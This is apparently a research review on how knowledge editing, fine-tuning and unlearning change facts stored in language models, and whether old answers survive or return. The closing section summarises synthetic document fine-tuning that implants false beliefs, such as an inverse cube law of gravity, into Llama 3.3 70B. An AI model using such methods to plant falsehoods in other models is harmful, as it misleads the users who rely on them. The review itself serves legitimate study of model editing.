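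In GPT-2 XL, removing the strongest component is nearly the same as subtracting the edit, much like switching off a LoRA update. The researchers restored the old answer this way without a copy of the original weights, so the edited weights must still contain enough information to reproduce the old behaviour. That rules out replacement in the strict sense, at least for most of these ROME edits. It doesn't show how the edit makes the model give the new answer, so it doesn't distinguish suppression from reweighting.

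Other editing methods were harder to reverse. With MEMIT, the original top word returned for at most 55% of edits in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit's changes are less concentrated, and in Llama 3 8B, Youssef and colleagues had to remove 2,162 components from each edited matrix, more than half of the total, to restore the original top word for 64% of edits.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits while keeping others in the same model. They trained a factor between 0 and 1 for each entry of the strongest components, instead of deleting whole components. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, this left 74% of the outputs for the other edits unchanged, compared with 21% when the components were deleted. Different edits are therefore at least partly separable, provided that there aren't too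 many of them. A shared mask can still work if every edit also depends on some common weights, but those weights can't account for the whole edit.

Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and examined the mechanism only in the two smaller models. Baser and colleagues have since repeated the mask experiment with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The masks restored the unedited model's top word for 62–83% of unseen edits, and for 56–79% when the test edits came from a different method than the training edits. All five methods calculate changes to selected weight matrices, so the results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. The edits also make invented changes to facts, and a real change of office-holder might leave a different balance between the old answer and the new one.

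## Fine-tuning on the new fact, and what later training does to it

The usual fine-tuning loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the new answer. It can fall almost to zero while much of what favours the old answer remains in the model.

### Raising one logit

Suppose a model chooses among ten names. Before training, the old answer has a logit of 3, the new answer has 1 and the other eight names have 0. Training raises the new answer's logit to 5 and changes nothing else.

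| | Old logit | New logit | Probability of old answer | Probability of new answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 1 | 65% | 9% | −2 |
| After training | 3 | 5 | 11% | 84% | 2 |
| After training, with a prompt that lowers the new logit by 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 50% | 30% | −0.5 |

The old answer's probability fell from 65% to 11% without any change in its logit, because the softmax now divides by a larger total. The old answer is still about 20 (e³) times as probable as any of the eight other names. The prompt in the last row can make the old answer the most probable again by lowering the new answer's logit by more than the margin of 2, without mentioning the old answer or raising its logit.

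Further training would widen the gap between the two logits, but it does not have to lower the old one either. When the new logit is 8, the new answer has a probability of 99% and the loss is about 0.01, so gradient descent makes only very small further changes.

### How shared weights hold up the old answer

Real training pushes the old logit down. The loss gradient on that logit equals the old answer's probability, which is 0.65 at the start of the example. But training can't adjust logits one at a time, because they all come from the same weights.

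*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, sets out a formula by Ren and Sutherland for this effect. For a single token and a small training step, the logit of word i changes by roughly

Δz_i = −η Σ_j K_ij g_j

Here η is the step size and g_j is the derivative of the loss with respect to word j's logit. K_ij measures how much an update to word j's logit also changes word i's logit. It should be large for the names of two politicians who have held the same office, because much of what makes one name likely also makes the other likely.

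In the ten-name example, with η and every K_ii set to 1, one step lowers the old logit by 0.65 and raises the new one by 0.91 if no push carries over between answers. The old answer's probability drops from 65% to 42%. If K between the old and new answers is 0.8 instead, the push on the new answer also raises the old logit by 0.73, slightly more than the 0.65 by which the direct push lowers it. The old answer's probability then stays at 65%, while the new answer's rises only from 9% to 12%. The new logit gains on the old one a fifth as fast as it would without the overlap.

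Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B with LoRA on changed facts from the MQuAKE dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of the old and new answers. The new answers became probable, but the old ones also kept a high probability. The researchers suggest that the two answers are so alike that learning one partly reactivates the other. This explanation fits the formula, though they did not measure K. It would also fit Davidson and colleagues' yes-or-no checks, in which fine-tuned models confirmed both versions of a fact.

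Sometimes the model doesn't learn the new answer. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) identifies conflict with the model's prior knowledge as one of five reasons why fine-tuning leaves some examples unlearned. In such a case, the model gives the old answer because it never learned the new one, so the result isn't evidence of what a successful update does.

### Training against the old answer

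One remedy is to weaken the old fact before teaching the new one. In *Forgetting before Learning*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a model on the old facts, subtract the resulting weight change from the original weights, and then fine-tune on the new facts. Their method, F-Learning, outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in most comparisons. Subtracting a LoRA update worked about as well as subtracting one from full fine-tuning, and sometimes better.

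*CoME* (2025) uses a similar subtraction in weight editing. It computes the weight change that would teach the model the old fact and removes it while writing the new one. It subtracts from only some of the parameters, because the same change also encodes some of the model's general language ability.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, CoRSA, trains a LoRA update to prefer the new answer over the old one. To the ordinary loss it adds direct preference optimization (DPO). If m₀ is the margin before training and m is the current margin, the added loss for one fact simplifies to

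L_DPO = −log σ(0.1 · (m − m₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The preference loss continues to widen the margin after the new answer has become more likely than the old one. In the ten-name example, when the margin rises from −2 to 2, the ordinary loss's gradient on the old logit falls from 0.65 to 0.11, while the preference loss's gradient on the margin shrinks by only about a fifth.

CoRSA also uses sharpness-aware minimization. Before each step, this method shifts the trained weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, and computes the gradient there. This favours weights that still work after a small disturbance, such as a later update. Each step needs two gradient computations, so training takes about twice as long.

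To compare the methods, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on 2,191 changes from CounterFact in one batch, then asked about the facts in new wording. The table gives percentages of the free-form answers to these paraphrased questions. The last two columns are calculated assuming that no answer counted as both old and new.

| Method | Old answer | New answer | Neither | Old answers as a share of old and new |
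|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.81 | 25.29 | 64.90 | 28% |
| MEMIT | 8.58 | 26.95 | 64.47 | 24% |
| F-Learning | 7.07 | 28.71 | 64.22 | 20% |
| CoRSA | 1.28 | 39.71 | 59.01 | 3% |

All four methods produced the new answer about 98–99% of the time when prompted with the wording used in training. On paraphrases, the most common result was a third answer, neither the old one nor the new one, which is partly why the old-answer rates look low. For example, after a MEMIT edit meant to move the Mandailing language from Indonesia to Poland, Llama-3.1-8B placed it in Australia.

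CoRSA also had the lowest rate of old answers on the other two datasets. Its rate was 2.21% on ZsRE and 0.03% on MQuAKE, compared with 6.80% and 3.57% for LoRA.

These rates have no baseline, because Nguyen and colleagues don't give the unedited model's rate on the same paraphrases. Some questions contain their old answer. One asks where the 2011 Cannes Film Festival took place, after an update that moved it from Cannes to Prescott, so a model could answer "Cannes" by copying the word from the question.

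CoRSA's training lowers the probability of the same outdated answers that the test counts. The rate would fall whether the training replaced the old facts, suppressed them or reweighted them, so CoRSA's low rate doesn't show that the old facts are gone.

F-Learning's subtraction seems to remove more than the old facts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen-3-4B scored 71.74% before updating and 58.29% after F-Learning on CounterFact. It scored 70.47% after LoRA and 70.81% after CoRSA.

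Developers can also suppress the old answer at the moment the model writes its reply. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, leave the weights alone and keep new facts in a separate store. When a question concerns one of them, their system, LightEdit, adds the fact to the prompt and adjusts the score of the reply's first token:

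score = log P(token, given the new fact and the question) − α · log P(token, given the question alone)

Log-probabilities are negative, so the subtraction raises every score, but much more for tokens that were unlikely without the new fact. Suppose adding the new fact to the prompt lowers the old answer's probability from 80% to 50% and raises the new answer's from 1% to 40%. With α = 0.5, the old answer scores −0.58 and the new one 1.39, so the model gives the new answer although the old one is still more probable. The adjustment can't separate two answers that start with the same token, such as "George H. W. Bush" and "George W. Bush".

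In Jung and colleagues' main comparison on CounterFact, LightEdit gave the new answer to 99.7% of the edited questions and 81.4% of paraphrases. LightEdit is designed to suppress the old answer, and switching off the adjustment and the fact store restores the original model.

### When an update should survive later training

Developers usually change a model again after updating it. They may add more facts or train it for a new task, and each change to the weights can shift the margin of a fact they didn't intend to affect.

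Nguyen and colleagues derive a condition under which the new answer is certain to stay ahead. Let γ be the margin after the update and Δ the later change to the LoRA weights. The gradient ∇m gives the slope of the margin, that is, how fast it changes as the weights move in each direction. Let κ be an upper limit on its curvature, meaning how fast that slope itself can change. Then the new answer stays more probable than the old one if

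γ > −⟨∇m, Δ⟩ + (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right is the loss of margin predicted from the slope, and the second is the most that the curvature could add to that loss.

Suppose the new answer has a margin of 2, and a later change to the model reduces that margin with an initial slope of 3 and a curvature of at most 4. A step of length 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3² = 1.08, which is less than 2, so the new answer is safe. A step of length 0.6 could reduce it by up to 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6² = 2.52, so the new answer is no longer guaranteed to survive. The largest possible reduction equals the margin at a step length of 0.5.

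The old answer doesn't necessarily return beyond that point. At a length of 0.6, the slope alone would leave a margin of 0.2, and the curvature could shift this by up to 0.72 either way. The margin is therefore between −0.52 and 0.92, and the model still gives the new answer over most of that range.

The condition explains why CoRSA aims for a large margin and low curvature. In this example, doubling the margin to 4 raises the safe length from 0.5 to 0.85, while halving the curvature raises it only to 0.56. But the condition covers only one wording of the question. It also compares only two answers, so it can hold even when a third becomes more likely than both.

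Reducing the overlap between successive updates might also shrink the slope term. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version of this with their 20 invented facts, adding a penalty that pushed each LoRA update towards directions that earlier updates had not used. The penalty reduced the overlap between updates from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so it probably wasn't what made the model lose earlier facts.

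### Old answers after training on other facts

Nguyen and colleagues also checked how often old answers appeared after a second round of training. They took the models updated on CounterFact, trained them further on MQuAKE, and tested the CounterFact facts again. They describe this as continual updating, but the second round covered different facts rather than revising the same ones.

| Method | Qwen-3-4B, after the first update | Qwen-3-4B, after the second round | Llama-3.1-8B, after the second round |
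|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.81% | 17.09% | 11.48% |
| MEMIT | 8.58% | 12.68% | 6.38% |
| F-Learning | 7.07% | 10.53% | 8.29% |
| CoRSA | 1.28% | 7.72% | 3.71% |

The second-round figures are the percentage of samples in which the old answer "reactivated", which could mean all samples with an old answer or only those in which it had disappeared and come back. On the first reading, CoRSA's rate rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly as much as LoRA's 7.3, so the preference training had hidden many old answers without removing what produced them. On the second reading, even more old answers came back. Either way, the results fit suppression or reweighting better than replacement.

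That conclusion holds only if the old answers came back more often than comparable wrong answers, which Nguyen and colleagues did not check. Many old answers in CounterFact are common ones, such as "French", and training on MQuAKE may have made common answers more likely regardless of the question.

The printed examples, about footballers who changed clubs, come from AToKe, a dataset of facts that change over time. They show both kinds of failure: returning to the old answer and giving a different wrong one. After an update changed Danny Welbeck's club from Manchester United to Arsenal and a batch of other transfers followed, the models updated with LoRA, MEMIT and F-Learning all went back to answering Manchester United. For Gary Cahill, who moved from Chelsea to Crystal Palace, only the LoRA model went back to Chelsea. The MEMIT model answered Arsenal, and the F-Learning model answered Nottingham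 Forest.

How can training on one player's transfer affect another player? The shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe is one possible way. In their model, each fact has a key, and all keys share a common component of strength α. During training on new facts, the internal state h of every old fact moves at a rate of about

dh/dt = −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The shift is faster the more the keys have in common. It is large when the new answers cluster in one part of the vocabulary, and mostly cancels out when they are spread across all of it. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of the old facts.

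They also found that recall of the old facts, which were about other people, first collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The result of a single test after a second round of training can therefore depend on which of these phases it falls in.

### Edits that fade into a third answer

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tracked the old answer through later training. They chose 50 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, meaning that the true answer's probability was at least 10 percentage points above the runner-up's. They edited these facts with ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN or single-layer fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, other CounterFact facts, film-review classification or instruction-response pairs. They also tracked 100 unedited facts for comparison.

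Editing lowered the model's score on the unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, and later fine-tuning hardly changed that score. Fine-tuning reduced the score on the edited facts more, by an amount that depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning task. ROME's edits survived best when the later training also consisted of short factual statements, and poorly after training on the other three tasks.

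When a ROME edit faded during training on web text, the old answer usually did not come back. On average, the edited answer's probability started above 99% and fell quickly, while related words gained and the original answer stayed improbable. Here is how the probabilities changed for the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", with Microsoft edited to Apple:

| Stage | Most probable words |
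|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After 0.4 passes through the web text | Apple 30%, Intel 18%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases the previous knowledge well. Among these studies, their result is the best evidence that the new fact replaces the old one. But applying masks or removing strong components brought old answers back in models edited with ROME, so a low probability for the old answer after fine-tuning isn't enough to show that the old fact was erased.

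The Microsoft example suggests a different explanation. Once the edit was no longer raising Apple's probability, Nokia recovered most of its original probability, but Microsoft stayed below 8%. Something was still lowering Microsoft's probability in particular. The edited layer may have lost the old fact, or part of the edit may lower the old answer's probability and survive fine-tuning.

The training text may also have biased the model against the old answers. To keep the model from relearning them, Wen and Zhang removed all text that contained the original answers or the main words of the prompts. The remaining text could mention Intel but not Microsoft, so training on it could make Intel more likely and Microsoft less likely, regardless of the edit. Removing other companies' names as well would test this.

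### When the old answer overtakes the new one

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The later training mostly used commonsense reasoning questions. The largest loss was in GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, where 25.27% of the edits that had worked stopped working after fine-tuning with LoRA. That figure comes from ZsRE, where an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, so a failure could be any other answer, not necessarily the outdated one.

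The CounterFact tests used the efficacy score, a forced choice between the old and new answers, so the share of failures is an outdated-preference rate. The table gives this rate before and after two kinds of fine-tuning. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

| Model, method and number of edits | After editing | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
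|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 | 0.9% | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 78.1% |

Under full fine-tuning, GPT-J kept nearly all its edits, while GPT-2 XL went back to preferring the old answer in 78% of cases, almost exactly the 77.8% that Meng and colleagues measured in the unedited model. If the edits had replaced the old facts and fine-tuning had then destroyed the edits, GPT-2 XL's preferences should have been closer to an even split. This result therefore favours explanations in which the old preference survived. Llama 2 did end up close to an even split, which fits the idea that the edits replaced the old facts and fine-tuning then removed the new ones, but also fits general damage to the model.

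The individual figures should be treated with caution. In another experiment with Llama 2, AlphaEdit and 1,000 edits, fine-tuning all layers left an outdated-preference rate of only 9.5%. Some rows of the published results also repeat the same numbers for different datasets.

Cheng and colleagues found that, in free answers, the model often produced a more common word of the same kind. For example, after fine-tuning on an edit that changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, the model said London. In another case, an edit changed the country of origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India @ 11* from India to Poland, but the model again said India. It may have copied the word "India" from the question.

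These free answers don't conflict with the forced-choice results, because "Paris" can be more probable than "Philadelphia" while "London" beats both.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how editing and fine-tuning changed the models' internal states. Fine-tuning moved the states much further than editing had, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit. Fine-tuning therefore did not simply undo the edit, which may be why the original answer often did not return.

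For Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, the outdated-preference rate was 4% before fine-tuning, 2% after training all layers, 34% after training only the edited layers and 28% after training only the unedited layers. The researchers had expected training only the unedited layers to protect the edits. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. Wen and Zhang had found the opposite in GPT-2 XL, where training only the layers after the fortieth, far from the edited layer, preserved edits as well as unedited facts. An edit can fail even if the weights that store it don't change, because the answer also depends on how later layers process it.

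Later edits can do the same damage as fine-tuning. According to *HiEdit* (2026), which presents an editing method of that name, when earlier methods were used on Llama-3-8B, the first 500 edits scored markedly lower after 5,000 edits. The scores don't separate outdated answers from other wrong answers.

### Deleted facts that partly return

Unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, is a cleaner test because no new answer competes with the old one. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as the same optimisation problem, except that editing targets the new answer and unlearning targets a neutral output that favours no answer.

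In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) deleted three facts from small models, one after another: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin. After each deletion he measured the negative log-likelihood of the Eiffel Tower answer, which is higher when the answer is less probable.

| Model | Before any deletion | After deleting the Eiffel Tower fact | After all three deletions |
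|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 | 13.20 | 9.88 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.05 | 8.91 | 4.85 |

In Qwen2-0.5B, the probability per token fell from 95% to 0.01% and then rose to 0.8%, and most of the recovery came after the Colosseum deletion. That is nearly a 60-fold increase, but the model would still almost never produce the answer. A third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, had barely learned the fact to begin with and showed little change.

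The recovery in Qwen3-0.6B is harder to interpret. Its vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so picking one at random would give a value of about 11.9. The deletion had pushed the answer below that level, and the later deletions brought it slightly above. A damaged model could drift that far without retrieving anything. Schessl used one set of facts, ran each sequence once and did not check whether wrong cities recovered as well. The Qwen2-0.5B result is mild evidence for suppression, and the Qwen3-0.6B result adds little.

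Other unlearning research supports the same idea. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back deleted content even when the text contains none of it, and attributes this to similar sentence structure in the two. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks whose stored rules researchers can read directly from the weights, and found that unrelated fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly along the line of the original erasure. This differs from the sideways movement that Cheng and colleagues saw in edited language models, and may help explain why deleted facts return more readily than edited ones.

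Unlearning researchers also control for guessing. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies networks trained on databases of facts, compares each unlearned network with one retrained without the deleted facts, after both receive the same further training. If the deleted facts come back only in the unlearned network, it must have kept some trace of them. The equivalent control for a changed fact would be a language model trained without the old answer, then given the same update and later training. If this control model named Manchester United as often as the updated model did, the return of the old answer would not show that the updated model had stored it.

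## Old facts in yes-or-no checks and in questions that follow from the change

Most of the tests so far ask for the changed fact itself and record which name the model gives or prefers. But users also propose a name and ask whether it is right, or ask about something that depends on the fact. Models that pass the direct test often still use the old answer in both situations. This doesn't necessarily mean that the old fact has survived the update, because a yes to the old answer is sometimes correct, and a model can often reach the old answer through other facts that nobody changed.

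### Confirming both the old fact and the new one

Davidson and colleagues used language models to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One invented fact is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and training could change all their weights. Once a model had learned the facts, the researchers replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training.

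After the switch, the models almost stopped giving the old answer to open questions. In yes-or-no checks, they accepted the new answer but also kept accepting the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They plot the results as curves without a table of the rates, and conclude only that an update "may" leave a model in this state.

Each check came in two forms, one asking whether the answer was correct and one asking whether it was incorrect, so a model that always said yes would do no better than chance. The models were also asked whether Hoibalbali, the invented cure, worked for a real disease such as malaria. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed during the update, so the models had not started to treat Hoibalbali as a cure for everything.

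They did not test an untaught cure for the same invented disease, reasoning that a question about an imaginary drug and an imaginary disease has no definite answer. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the old cure's acceptance rate comes from memory and how much from a habit of saying yes. Commercial models also accept many false statements. In the same study, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true statements about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, but rejected only 64% of false ones. With more reasoning effort, it accepted 90% of the true statements and rejected 61% of the false ones.

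Another of their experiments suggests why the old yes might survive. They continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences about unrelated facts, without updating anything. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their yes-or-no accuracy declined more slowly and then levelled off, higher in the larger models. The models had also learned to confirm facts before they could state them. Recognising a fact therefore seems to require less than recalling it. After an update, what remains of the old fact may be too weak for the model to state it but strong enough for the model to confirm it. If so, the old fact could disappear from free answers without anything blocking it.

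As recall fell sharply, the loss on the original sentences rose, but yes-or-no accuracy held up. Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers could therefore miss what the yes-or-no check detects.

### Relations that allow only one answer

The new sentences did not state that Hoibalbali had stopped working. A disease can have two cures, so someone who reads about a second one should still answer yes when asked about the first. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this omission and argue that real updates rarely state that the old fact has ended. That seems wrong for changes of office, since a report on a new prime minister normally names the old one. It is more plausible for prices or records, where a web page may just show the new figure.

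*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping relations with one clearly expected answer, such as capital cities, and leaving out ones such as "has child", where a different answer may also be true. Davidson and colleagues do not separate their update results by type of relation. A better experiment would compare the two types and, for half of the facts, add a sentence saying that the old answer no longer holds. If the model stopped saying yes to the old answer for those facts, the multi-verse state would be a reasonable reading of incomplete text.

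Davidson and colleagues ran one test in which only one answer can be right, because it uses the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States that has one song in each position. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a particular song had held a particular position in a given week. The wrong songs either had held the same position up to five weeks earlier or later, or were drawn at random from the top ten.

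Both models rejected songs from a nearby week less often than random songs. In a regression that controls for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were 42% lower for the nearby songs with GPT 5.4 (coefficient −0.54) and 37% lower with Gemini 3 Flash (−0.47). A model that rejected 80% of the random songs would reject about 70% of the nearby ones. The difference was largest at one week and shrank as the distance approached five weeks.

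So a relation that allows only one answer does not fully protect a model from accepting a former one. But the question names the week, and the wrong song is as likely to come from a later week as from an earlier one. Gemini 3 Flash accepted wrong songs from earlier and later weeks about equally often, which looks more like an imprecise memory of dates than a preference for old facts. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept those from earlier weeks. However, a song that was third last week is also likely to be near third place this week, so a model that remembers positions only roughly would make the same mistake. The regression covers only the rejection of wrong songs, so it doesn't show how often a model accepted both the right song and the wrong one.

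### The "outdated issue" and DISCO

When a fact changes, the answers to questions that depend on it usually change too. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in London instead of Paris, its answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower located in?" should also change. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge*, found that edited models often still answer "France", and named this the outdated issue.

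They measure it in tokens, not facts:

OE = (tokens that occur in the original model's answer but not in the correct new one) / (all tokens the model generates)

Outdated error (OE) is the percentage of tokens in a reply that are outdated. A ten-token reply with one outdated token scores 10%, even if that token is the entire answer. An OE of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave the old answer to 30% of the questions.

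After MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave exactly the new answer to 98% of direct questions, but exactly the right answer to only 1.35% of zsRE questions that need one step of reasoning beyond the edited fact, with an OE of 30.35%. For ROME, the figures were 99%, 2.70% and 15.62%. Fine-tuning had the highest OE, 48.83%, but the fine-tuned model gave exactly the new answer to just 0.1% of direct questions. It had learned almost none of the new facts, so most of its old answers are cases of absence.

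Their remedy, DISCO, changes how the model picks each token. It starts from in-context editing, so the new fact is in the prompt. DISCO compares the probabilities with and without the new fact and exaggerates the difference:

Δ = P(with the new fact) − P(without it)

score = P(with the new fact) + α · Δ

Suppose the new fact lowers "France" from 70% to 50% and raises "England" from 5% to 30%. "France" is still ahead, but with α = 1, the value Sun and colleagues use, "France" scores 50 − 20 = 30 and "England" scores 30 + 25 = 55. DISCO also sets any positive Δ to zero for tokens in the old answer and in the edited fact. Otherwise, the prompt's mention of London could lead the model to name London as the country.

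LightEdit, described in the previous section, later used a similar contrast, but on log-probabilities and only for the first token.

The table compares DISCO with IKE, an existing method of in-context editing, on Llama-2-7b. The last two rows are percentages of questions.

| Measure | zsRE, IKE → DISCO | CounterFact, IKE → DISCO |
|---|---|---|
| Old-answer tokens (OE) | 8.23% → 5.78% | 37.49% → 36.34% |
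| Tokens wrongly repeated from the edited fact | 17.64% → 6.09% | 0.33% → 0.08% |
| Reasoning questions answered exactly right | 10.90% → 33.46% | 0% → 0% |
| Unrelated questions with exactly the same answer as before | 22.08% → 30.95% | 17.75% → 9.80% |

DISCO tripled the share of exactly right answers on zsRE. The drop in old answers explains only part of this gain, since repetition of words from the edited fact fell much more. On CounterFact, DISCO barely reduced old answers. On both datasets, it also changed the answers to most unrelated questions. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a classifier that decides whether a question concerns an edit.

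The measurements of Δ on zsRE are more useful for explaining why models give old answers. Adding the new fact raised the probability of the correct answer about 94.5% of the time, but often not enough for the model to give that answer. This is consistent with reweighting, which is expected with in-context editing because it leaves the weights that favour the old answer unchanged.

An answer of "France" is harder to interpret when the update was an edit to the model's weights. The training data probably stated many times that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and the model may store that as a separate fact. It could then answer "France" without using the tower's city, even if the edit had completely replaced Paris with London. The old answer to a reasoning question is therefore good evidence that the update failed to spread to related facts, but weak evidence that the model still stores the old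 version of the edited fact.

### Deducing the original fact

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) measures whether someone could deduce the original fact from an edited model's answers to other questions. In the paper's main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school of magic. If the edited model still places Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, someone could deduce from those two answers that Harry's school is Hogwarts.

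KnowGIC is a set of 1,406 chains of one to five questions. To find these chains, researchers ask the unedited model about a fact and have it reason step by step. The model then splits its reasoning into triples, and people remove mistakes and add missing links. Only 24 of the chains have a single question, which asks for the edited fact directly.

For every question in a chain, p is the share of the model's replies that contain the original answer. The strength of a chain with n questions is

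R = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

If R is the strength before the edit and R′ the strength after it, the Indirect Fact Recovery score, or IFR, is a weighted average of the ratio between them:

IFR = [Σ (R′ / R) / √n] / [Σ 1 / √n]

The sums include all chains that worked before the edit. If a two-question chain had p = 1 for both questions before the edit, and 0.9 and 0.8 afterwards, its ratio is 0.72. The square root gives longer chains less weight.

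The Harry Potter edit used AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B and had an efficacy score of 100%, yet 80 of the 100 chains from Harry to Hogwarts still led the model to Hogwarts. Two-step chains kept 81% of their strength, and five-step chains kept 40%. When asked the direct question several times, the model still brought up Hogwarts at a fifth of the original rate. The published overall IFR of 0.780 looks too high, because applying the formula to the published scores for each chain length gives about 0.63.

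The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B on all of KnowGIC. RECT and PRUNE are two other editing methods. Preservation is the average share of the original answer rate that remains for related facts about other subjects, such as Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts.

| Method | Efficacy | IFR, direct question only | IFR, all chains | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.413 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
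| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.434 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.178 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.173 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

The second column comes closest to measuring how often a model gives the outdated answer. After AlphaEdit, the original answer appeared in replies to direct questions 41% as often as before, although the edits scored 96% on efficacy. Some of those replies may also give the new answer. The efficacy scores are all consistent with 24 edits, so one edit changes a score by about four percentage points.

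The methods with the lowest IFR also did the most damage to related facts. ROME kept only 68.5% of them on average. If each question in a five-step chain independently suffered the same loss, the chain would keep 0.685⁵, or about 15%, of its strength, even without any targeted removal of the old fact. ROME's measured figure for five-step chains was 6%. General damage could explain much of the drop, so a low IFR alone doesn't show that an edit thoroughly removed the old fact.

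A high IFR doesn't show that the model still stores the old fact. The score multiplies answers to separate questions, and the reader deduces the old fact from them. Even if the edit had erased Harry's attendance at Hogwarts, a reader could still infer it from the model's answer about his house. To prevent this, an edit would have to change facts that its author never mentioned, without changing the ones that should stay.

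When a fact changes in the real world, a model should keep many of those links. An updated model should still know that Labour won the British election of 2024 and that Keir Starmer led the party at the time. These facts imply that Starmer was prime minister, which is correct for 2025 and outdated only if the model applies it to the present. ThinkEval's chains have no dates, so they can't be used to distinguish a correct answer about 2025 from an outdated one about the present.

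### Training on thousands of documents

The best evidence for deeper change comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

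For each fact, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. From this they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages, and trained a LoRA update on the mixture. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single statements and edited each one into the model. For the system prompt, they had Claude write 20 versions and kept the most convincing.

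The facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent events covered in that text, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson's move to the LIV tour. A third group contained subtle technical errors, and a fourth contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

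To test generality, the researchers asked, for example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and models with the system prompt generally applied the false fact in such tasks. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and giving it more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help.

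AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it links a short subject to a short object. Slocum and colleagues report that statements stripped of context no longer connected with one another, while longer ones blurred the internal states that the method edits. A simple change of office-holder would suit AlphaEdit better, but the reasoning questions and ThinkEval's chains show similar failures even with short facts.

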